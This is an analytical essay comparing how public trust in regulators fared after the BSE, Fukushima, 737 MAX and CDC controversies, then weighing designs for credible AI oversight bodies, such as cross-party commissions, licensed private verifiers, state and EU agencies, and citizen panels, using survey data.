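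People who accept nuclear power often do so reluctantly. JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査 (2024年度)* (2025), a survey by a foundation that promotes knowledge of nuclear energy, found that 58.1% of 1,200 respondents in October 2024 accepted its use for the time being. According to JAIF, that total combines 18.3% who wanted to keep nuclear power at its pre-accident level or expand it with 39.8% who wanted to use it only for now.

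Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a plant on Japan's west coast, offers the clearest sign that the reform did not fully restore confidence. The NRA approved two of its reactors under the new standards in 2017. Eight years later, 61% of people living within 30 kilometres said the conditions for a restart had not been met, according to Jiji Press' *Over 60 Pct Negative about Restart of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Plant* (2025). They may have had good reasons unrelated to the regulator, since the plant belongs to the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi and a safe restart also depends on things the NRA doesn't control, such as local evacuation plans. But the reformed regulator's approval was evidently not enough to reassure most of the residents who would be most at risk in an accident.

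### The US aviation regulator after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the aircraft, and it grounded the planes only after many other countries had done so. In a poll taken soon afterwards, most people who fly thought the FAA could have responded better and acted sooner, according to YouGov's *A majority (56%) believe that flying these days is “very safe”*.

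They still thought flying in general was safe, as the title of the YouGov article indicates, but they were wary of the aircraft involved. MPR News' *737 Max scandal cuts Boeing's once rock-solid image* (2019) reports a survey of about 2,000 air travellers in which more than 80% said they would avoid the 737 MAX for its first six months back in service, and more than half said they would pay extra to do so. They may have acted differently once they were choosing between ticket prices.

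The FAA's history suggests that formally separating regulation from promotion may not be enough to make a regulator independent. Congress removed the agency's legal duty to promote air travel in 1996, but two decades later the FAA still depended on the manufacturer's own staff to certify aircraft on its behalf. Congress addressed this more directly in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over those employees.

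It is hard to tell whether the law restored trust. The share of Americans with at least moderate confidence in federal agencies to keep air travel safe was 62% in January 2024 and 55% in February 2025, according to AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation*. This comparison starts five years after the crashes, and the first poll came just after new problems with Boeing aircraft. The question also covered federal agencies in general. About three-quarters of Americans trusted the airlines, more than trusted the agencies that regulate them.

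The fall in confidence between 2024 and 2025 had at least two possible causes. A deadly crash in Washington in January 2025 may have worried people. Fortune (2025) reported that the share who considered flying safe dropped from 71% to 64%. But Donald Trump had also replaced Joe Biden as president. FOX 5 New York's *Is flying still safe?* reported that confidence in the agencies fell from about seven in ten Democrats to six in ten and also fell among independents, while Republicans' confidence did not change. A crash should have worried people in both parties, but Republicans' new confidence in their own administration may have offset its effect on them.

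### The CDC during and since the pandemic

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) mainly advises and has few of the FAA's powers to approve or ban products, but states draw on its recommendations when deciding which vaccines to require for schoolchildren. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people feared the virus and looked to the CDC for guidance. In March 2020, about 85% of Americans trusted it at least a fair amount, with little difference between the parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *RFK Jr. vaccine changes have hurt trust, with even some Republicans wary*. Trust then fell sharply among Republicans. Many of them objected to restrictions and vaccine mandates, and some feared the vaccines themselves.

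The CDC tried to regain trust in August 2022, when its director, Rochelle Walensky, admitted that its performance had fallen short and announced a reorganisation. In polls by Harvard's school of public health, trust in the CDC stayed between 74% and 78% from 2022 to 2025, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations*. The reorganisation therefore produced no obvious gain, although it may have prevented a fall.

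A far more drastic overhaul came in 2025, when the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Kennedy, a longtime critic of vaccines, argued that the government had to restore public trust in them, and he called the dismissals a "clean sweep". Audacy's *Trust in the CDC is at its lowest in 5 years* reports that the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, also lost her job and that a deputy of Kennedy's took over. In January 2026 the administration cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children.

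Trust fell after these changes, though the two main series of polls show different results for Republicans. KFF, a health research organisation, asks about trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information. WYDaily (2025), a local news site, reported KFF's figures for the Biden administration and spring 2025, and KFF (2026) published those for January 2026. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) covers trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general, and Scientific American reported the results by party.

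| Poll | Date | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | Biden administration | 63% | 88% | 40% |
| KFF | Spring 2025 | 59% | 70% | 51% |
| KFF | January 2026 | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard | Spring 2025 | 77% | 92% | 63% |
| Harvard | Spring 2026 | 50% | 34% | 67% |

KFF's first two rows show that overall trust fell by only four points after Trump returned to office, because an 11-point rise among Republicans partly offset an 18-point fall among Democrats. Much of this change probably reflects which party was in power, as with Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI.

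Between spring 2025 and January 2026, KFF found that trust in the CDC fell by 15 points among Democrats and eight among Republicans. Party loyalty can't explain the decline among Republicans, whose own party was still in office. Harvard's poll instead shows a small rise among Republicans. The polls may differ because KFF asks specifically about vaccines, where Kennedy's changes were most disruptive. A Republican could like the CDC's new dietary or other advice and still doubt its advice on vaccination. By mid-2026, about half of all adults in KFF's series trusted the CDC on vaccines (KFF), still far below the level at the start of the pandemic.

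In January 2026, after the overhaul, fewer than half of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike were confident that the health agencies act independently or base their decisions on science, according to KFF (2026). Britain had tried to move politicians further from the experts who judge food safety, whereas an American cabinet secretary removed the expert advisers on health and chose their successors. New leaders may win over people who disliked the old ones, but they give everyone else a reason to see the agency as partisan. Brian Castrucci, a public health specialist quoted by PBS News, noted that Republican approval might fall again under a Democratic president.

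### Demand for strict rules after trust fell

In the Harvard poll, trust in the CDC fell by 27 points in a year, but support for childhood vaccine requirements remained strong in both parties. This is the best evidence from the four cases that people can lose trust in an authority and still support rules. States set the requirements, so people can support them without supporting the CDC. Many people also favoured a shorter list of recommended vaccines, so agreement that vaccines should be required left room for disagreement about which ones.

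In the other cases, surveys measured trust or concern more often than demand for rules, so the evidence on that demand is weaker. Distrust of the British government on food safety coincided with support for a stronger regulator. Cunningham, a minister, described an "overwhelming consensus" for reform in the public consultation. Ministers have an incentive to say such things, but large retailers such as Marks and Spencer also backed an independent agency. People who criticised the FAA in 2019 thought it should have acted sooner. Most residents near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa took a stricter view than the regulator that had approved the plant's reactors.

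It is unclear whether British demand for strict food rules fell once trust recovered. Concern about food poisoning fell from 61% in March 2001 to 32% in 2012, which might have made people less interested in regulation, or might mean they thought the rules were working. Pidgeon's 2003 survey on GM food regulators suggests that demand for independent regulation, at least, was still high three years after the new agency opened.

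Whether distrust of a regulator leads people to want stricter rules seems to depend on how they think it failed. After BSE, Fukushima and the 737 MAX crashes, people thought the authorities had been too lenient or too close to the industry, so losing trust in them was a reason to want stricter control. During the pandemic, many Republicans thought the health agencies had interfered too much, so their distrust could go with wanting fewer rules. Most Americans say the government has done too little about AI, so their distrust looks more like the first kind, but that could change if a regulator imposed rules that people found intrusive.

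The failures of these four regulators were also unusually easy to see. People could watch a reactor building explode on television or count the dead after a plane crash, and investigators could trace the cause. Even so, ten years passed between the discovery of BSE and the government's admission that it had probably killed people. If an AI system wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that it made the decision. An AI regulator could therefore fail for years without losing much trust or provoking the public anger that pushed governments to reform the others.

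## What could make an AI oversight body credible to people who distrust the state

Independent experts usually come first when pollsters ask Americans whom they would trust to regulate AI. But somebody has to appoint the experts, pay them and give them legal powers, and in almost every proposal that is the government. The designers of an AI oversight body therefore have to give it state powers without asking people to trust the politicians who run the state.

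### Whom people say they would trust

In late summer 2025, the American nonprofit Fathom asked 2,036 people how much they trusted various groups to make sure AI is developed with proper guardrails. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) gives a rating for each group. In October 2026, Navigator Research instead let people choose up to three regulators from a list.

| Possible overseer | Fathom: trust "a lot" or "some" | Navigator: among up to three choices |
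|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 48% |
| AI companies | 50% | 21% |
| State agencies | 44% | – |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 33% (a new agency for AI) |
| Elected officials in Washington | 35% | – |
| An international organisation | – | 21% |
| None of those listed | – | 17% |

AI companies do much better in Fathom's survey than in Navigator's poll, probably because of the format. Fathom's respondents could say they had "some" trust in every group listed, while Navigator's could choose only three groups. Companies also build guardrails themselves, so trusting them to do that is different from trusting them to regulate.

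Fathom has a stake in the answers because it campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government would license to check AI systems. In its summary, Fathom reports that only 35% trust "the federal government", but that figure is for elected officials in Washington. Federal agencies scored 42%, and the gap fits the distinction between partial and impartial institutions. Fathom also described the experts as including people "from groups representing the public interest", which may have raised their score.

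The experts' lead over federal agencies was 19 points among Democrats, 15 among independents and only six among Republicans, whose party held the presidency. Independent experts may therefore appeal to people partly because they don't work for a president from the opposing party.

Many voters who hold AI companies responsible for safety also want the government to regulate AI. *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026), a Verasight survey of 2,840 registered voters, reports that 43% thought the companies developing AI should be "primarily responsible" for its safety, against 28% for the government and 26% for an independent third party. But responsibility for safety is different from authority over it, and most people would probably call carmakers responsible for safe brakes and still want someone else to test the brakes. In the same survey, 57% wanted significant government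 regulation of AI, 34% wanted some and only 9% wanted minimal regulation. At least 34 of the 43 percentage points for companies must therefore have come from people who wanted some or significant regulation.

More people want the government to set AI safety rules than want companies to. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, among 1,007 likely voters, 62% preferred government-led safety standards and 24% preferred company-led ones. In a second Verasight survey, of 1,690 adults in June 2026, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 16% thought the companies should. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) also reports that 43% thought the industry's own proposals for regulation mainly served the companies, while 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

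The word "independent" is popular partly because people can decide for themselves what it means. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% support for independent safety standards but didn't specify who would be independent of whom. A real oversight body would have a director with a history, a funding source and a record of decisions, and each would give some people a reason to object. The published results also don't separate people who distrust the government from everyone else, so the polls can't show how many distrustful people an expert body would win over.

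### Appointments, money and staff

When one party's appointees run a regulator, the other party's voters tend to lose trust in it, as many Democrats did in the CDC. A commission with members from both parties would give each side someone to keep watch. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who has been a fellow at Fathom, proposes a version of this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Some seats would go to officials with relevant expertise, such as the head of the national standards institute. Congress and the president would fill the others, ideally with researchers from outside government.

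Cross-party appointment could keep one side from losing confidence in the body after every election. Most people in both parties would probably still have doubts, since Pew found that majorities lacked confidence even when their own party held the presidency. Cross-party commissions can also deadlock, and they offer little protection if a president or minister can dismiss the members.

Secure funding should protect a regulator from pressure by politicians and companies. Politicians can cut the budget of an agency that annoys them, and companies that pay their examiners can look for lenient ones. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a central fund to separate the people who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out. If a company disputes a finding, the fund's administrator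 would choose a second set of evaluators and pay them from a protected reserve.

A guaranteed budget also protects an agency that does its job badly, because lawmakers lose an easy way to punish it. If the money comes from a levy on AI companies, some people will suspect capture even if the companies have no say in how the agency spends it. Few voters are likely to know how a regulator is funded, though, so funding probably affects trust mostly through what it allows the regulator to do.

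Rules on moving between the agency and the industry address staff's hopes of a future industry job, which De Chiara and Schwarz describe. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards of private regulators, and capping the proportion of staff who come from industry. These rules would do less about a shared outlook. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the few people now qualified to evaluate advanced AI often share professional and social circles with the companies' staff and hold similar views about which risks matter. As a longer-term solution, they describe training more evaluators and testing their skills independently, as forensic laboratories do. Until that happens, strict limits on hiring from industry would leave an agency with fewer people who understand what they are inspecting.

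### Evidence, competence and powers

An agency that publishes its evidence and reasons needs less trust, because outsiders can check its work. Most people will never read a technical report, but they may trust a university, newspaper or campaign group that does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly argues for relying on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. In Verasight's June survey, 89% of respondents wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems.

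Publishing test results can expose trade secrets or help attackers, so Kalkar and colleagues propose publishing in tiers. The company and the body that supervises the evaluators would receive the full report, and standard-setters would receive anonymous findings pooled from many evaluations. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. Evaluators could report "insufficient evidence", so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information. This is sensible for security, but the public, including the people with the most doubts, would get the least evidence.

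Visible technical competence has better support from research than most of the other features. Rimkutė and Mazepus's experiment found that information about expertise raised the legitimacy of a food agency, and European surveys link belief in politicians' competence to support for climate policy. In Fathom's focus groups, people worried that the government couldn't keep up with AI and that regulators lacked expertise. An AI agency could address these worries by finding a dangerous flaw that a developer had missed and making the discovery public. It would need to pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff, and would often have to hire from them.

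People who expect a regulator to be weak will want to see it act against large firms. In a June Verasight survey, 80% of respondents supported letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But such a power makes an agency more worth capturing and may alarm people who fear the state more than they fear AI companies.

Narrow powers and court review are meant for the second group. Ball would let a government commission license private regulators, investigate them and revoke their licences, but not write broad rules of its own. Kalkar and colleagues would make evaluators show that each request for a company's information is proportionate to the risk, and would have an impartial arbitrator settle disputes. The European Union (EU) already requires researchers who request data from online platforms to meet a similar test. Court review goes further, since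 it lets a company or citizen who distrusts the agency appeal to a different institution. But it also lets companies with large legal budgets delay decisions, which matters when developers release new models every few months.

A body with narrow powers may also have no authority over the harms that worry people. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would allow government action only when an evaluation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When Navigator asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose threats to safety and security, 35% economic effects such as job losses, and 35% social effects such as fake content. Someone worried about economic or social effects might support a regulator for catastrophes and still feel unprotected from those harms.

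### Fair procedure and citizen panels

The psychologist Tom Tyler is closely associated with the view that people who think a decision process was fair come to trust the officials behind it and cooperate with them, even if they dislike the result. If this is right, an AI agency could win over people who distrust the state by hearing all sides, perhaps through a panel of randomly chosen citizens.

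Earle and Siegrist (2008), in *On the Relation Between Trust and Fairness in Environmental Risk Management*, suspected that this works only when people don't care much about the issue. In 2004 they mailed questionnaires to randomly chosen addresses, and 525 people in Washington State and 759 in German-speaking Switzerland replied. Every participant read about officials who took expert advice on a risk. In one version, the officials also openly consulted a broad range of citizens, while in the other they skipped this to save time and money. The resulting policy either tightened or loosened controls on the hazard.

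The Americans read about an issue that people in a pretest had considered either unimportant (medical X-rays) or important (the depletion of natural resources such as fish stocks and forests). The Swiss all read about genetically engineered food, and Earle and Siegrist grouped them by how much the issue mattered to them. The table, calculated from the published group averages, shows how much each feature changed average trust in the officials on a five-point scale.

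| | Effect of public participation | Effect of tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| US: medical X-rays (less important) | +0.20 | −0.13 |
| US: depletion of resources (more important) | +0.07 | +0.57 |
| Switzerland: people who cared less about engineered food | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Switzerland: people who cared more | −0.06 | +0.60 |

When people cared about the issue, they trusted officials who tightened controls much more than officials who loosened them, and public participation made no detectable difference. Participation clearly raised trust only for medical X-rays, and the effect was small. The Swiss who cared about engineered food rated the open process as fairer, by about a third of a point, but didn't trust the officials more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fairness produces trust.

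The experiment is a limited test of Tyler's account. The two procedures differed only slightly, since officials advised by experts made the decision in both. Reading about a consultation is also a weaker experience than taking part in one. Earle and Siegrist measured trust and willingness to support the officials, not legitimacy, so a fair process might still increase a body's legitimacy. They also accept that fairness can create trust when people know little else about the decision-makers, as would be the case with a new AI agency at first.

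Still, the results suggest that fair procedure will do least to win the trust of people who are very worried about AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many of them would probably judge an AI regulator by how strict it is, so one that consulted widely and then approved everything probably wouldn't reassure them. People who find AI regulation excessive might distrust a strict regulator even if it listened carefully.

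The case for citizen panels is modest. In the German climate experiment, proposals from randomly chosen citizens were less popular than those from experts. Earle and Siegrist also cite research in which people's sense of fairness depended more on whether their views got a favourable response than on whether they could express them. Governments that want a panel to increase trust may therefore have to act on some of its advice, which means giving influence to unelected people.

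### Government agencies in the US, Britain and the EU

A government agency can demand documents, impose fines and stop a release, which a private body can't do on its own authority. But its dependence on politicians can be a serious weakness, as the American agency shows.

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, assesses the safety of new AI systems. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). A new director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent head since. It has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

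Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become informally involved in supervising the US AI testing center. Reuters relayed a news report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to two of the president's appointees (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). A separate group for AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence, includes the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). In August, the administration finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it still hadn't released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

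CAISI lacks secure funding, stable leadership, published evidence and distance from politicians. Some people think that working closely with the White House could bring it more money and attention, which might make it more competent. That could reassure Americans who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI, but probably not those who distrust the president.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money but began as a research body inside a government department, with no power to license developers or block a model. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much more authority. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order restrictions on them. From August 2026 it can also fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

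The EU has gone furthest on enforcement, but its AI Office is no more separate from the executive than the British institute is. Europeans who fear that AI companies will ignore the rules have reason to prefer the EU's arrangement, though those who distrust the Commission itself, as many supporters of Germany's AfD presumably do, may find a powerful AI Office less acceptable than a weak one.

### Licensed private verifiers

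Under private governance, the state does less of the regulating itself. In Ball's 2025 proposal, a government commission licenses several private regulators, which publish safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Developers choose whether to join. Those that meet the standards can't be sued for harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it has certified then loses this protection.

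Ball's case is mainly practical. Private bodies could change their standards faster than an agency, and competition between them should limit cost and complexity. Companies might share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body than with a government that could use it against them. Ball also argues that lawsuits, the default way to police AI in the United States, are unpredictable and expensive, and that only about half of the money reaches victims.

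Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, whose *Regulatory Markets* inspired Ball's proposal, argue that governments struggle to turn legal goals into technical requirements, and that leaving the standards to industry takes value judgements away from the public. They want democratic governments to set the goals and licensed private regulators to find ways of meeting them. Mueller (2026) makes a related case for private technical standards, arguing that they draw on more expertise than traditional regulation and adapt faster, but acknowledges that they are not binding and that industry may capture them.

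Private oversight bodies could appeal to people who distrust the state because officials would never decide whether a particular AI model is acceptable. But these bodies would still need government licences, and Fathom found that only 43% of Americans were confident that government and technology companies could work together on AI guardrails.

People who distrust the industry have more reason to object to private certification. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay for AI Frontiers, points out that developers would usually choose and pay the bodies that certify them, so a strict verifier might lose customers to a lenient one. Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a risk, so they would have a reason to inspect carefully.

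Ball's answer to this objection is that a lenient regulator could lose its licence. If developers flocked to such a regulator, one scandal could lead to revocation, and all of them would lose their protection from lawsuits. But this threat may be weakest where it matters most, because officials might not dare to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified most of the industry. Doing so would expose all those developers to lawsuits overnight.

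An essay in The Dispatch argues that developers join the system to avoid lawsuits, so they would have less reason to accept private oversight if judges settled on clear and moderate rules for AI. It also objects that private governance moves the important decisions away from established legal institutions, which people may trust more than companies or politicians.

The proposal's backers may add to these suspicions. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which private regulators would oversee. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported two California laws on AI auditing that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, while a software trade association opposed them. Industry support doesn't make a law bad, but it won't reassure people who already suspect the industry's motives.

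Lawmakers have begun to act on the idea anyway. The table, based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of American legislation, shows how far the main laws and one bill in Congress go.

| Law or bill | Status in 2026 | Must developers undergo checks? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted in September | No. Verifiers can apply to the state for official status |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | No. A pilot with up to five approved verifiers |
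| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Yes. Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal) | Introduced in July | Yes. Assessments of the largest developers every six months |

California's second law also creates a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Voluntary schemes are unlikely to satisfy people who expect companies to avoid scrutiny, since the least careful developers can opt out. Illinois doesn't let developers opt out and requires auditors to be financially independent of the companies, but its law doesn't specify who decides which auditors qualify.

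In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators embedded on a company's terms may come to serve the company's purposes, and note that disagreements have already arisen over publishing the findings.

### State regulators and an international body

State regulation has an appeal for people who distrust Washington. No single party controls every state, so a change of president can't weaken all the regulators at once. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 70% wanted states to keep some authority.

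That 70% includes 50% of voters who wanted states to act only until Congress passes federal rules and 20% who wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. Fathom's respondents trusted state agencies hardly more than federal ones. Most supporters of state action therefore do not appear to have special faith in states, and may mainly want somebody to act. The drawback of state oversight is that companies could face many different sets of rules, as the trade association argued in California, and a state agency may have far fewer technical staff than the developers it oversees.

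An international body could address a problem that no country can solve alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that a country that makes its own AI systems safe may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems.

But in Navigator's poll, an international organisation was no more popular than AI companies. Ball sees no current path to such a body because of the rivalry between the United States and China, and doubts that it could enforce limits without global surveillance of how people use AI. An international regulator would be worse for people who distrust the state because officials seem remote, since voters in any one country could do little to change it.

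### Matching remedies to doubts

Distrust of the state covers several doubts, and a feature that reduces one may not reduce another. The table pairs each doubt with the features most likely to help. The pairings follow from the evidence and arguments above, but researchers have tested few of them directly on people who hold the relevant doubt.

| Doubt | Features most likely to help | Main cost |
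|---|---|---|
| Officials will abuse their powers | Narrow powers, court review | Slower decisions, some harms left out |
| Industry will control the regulator | Conflict-of-interest rules, funding that companies can't direct | Fewer experienced staff |
| The other party will run it | Cross-party appointments, protection from dismissal | Deadlock, weaker control by voters |
| Officials don't understand AI | Well-paid specialists, public test results | Closer ties to industry |
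| The rules won't be enforced | Mandatory checks, power to block a release | More to gain from capture, more to fear from abuse |
| Experts will ignore ordinary people | Citizen panels that influence decisions | Delay, little effect on people who care most |

Several of these remedies work against each other, such as enforcement and narrow powers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the power to block models raises support for a regulator from 40% to 70% among people who fear it will be too weak, and lowers support from 50% to 30% among people who fear abuse. If the two groups are equal in size, total support rises from 45% to 50%. If the first group makes up less than 40% of the total, support falls. A designer can't tell which case applies from polls that ask only whether people trust the government.

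Court review could ease this conflict, since judges can closely supervise an agency's use of strong powers. The conflict between competence and independence from industry will be harder to resolve until more evaluators train outside the AI companies.

Independence from politicians also conflicts with electoral accountability. If ministers can't dismiss a regulator's leaders or cut its budget, voters can't change its decisions by changing the government. People who distrust politicians may welcome that, but people who distrust unelected experts will object to it. When Kennedy replaced the CDC's vaccine advisers, many Democrats saw political interference in science, while his supporters could see an elected government bringing experts under control.

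A common compromise is for elected lawmakers to decide which risks matter and for independent specialists to check whether AI systems meet the requirements. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes this division of work, and Kalkar and colleagues also want lawmakers, not verifiers, to decide which risks justify regulation. In practice, the two jobs are hard to separate. If a law requires a model to be "reasonably safe", someone still has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping a terrorist is reasonable. That decision is a value judgement, as Pollak argued about risk regulation in general, and the specialists would often make it.

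A regulator could also acquire its powers in stages. It might start by testing models and publishing the results, then gain the power to block releases once it has a record that people can judge. Earle and Siegrist distinguish trust, which rests on shared values, from confidence, which rests on past performance, and a new agency has no past performance. Adding powers gradually would suit people who fear abuse of power, but it would leave the regulator weakest in its first years, when action matters most to people who fear AI.
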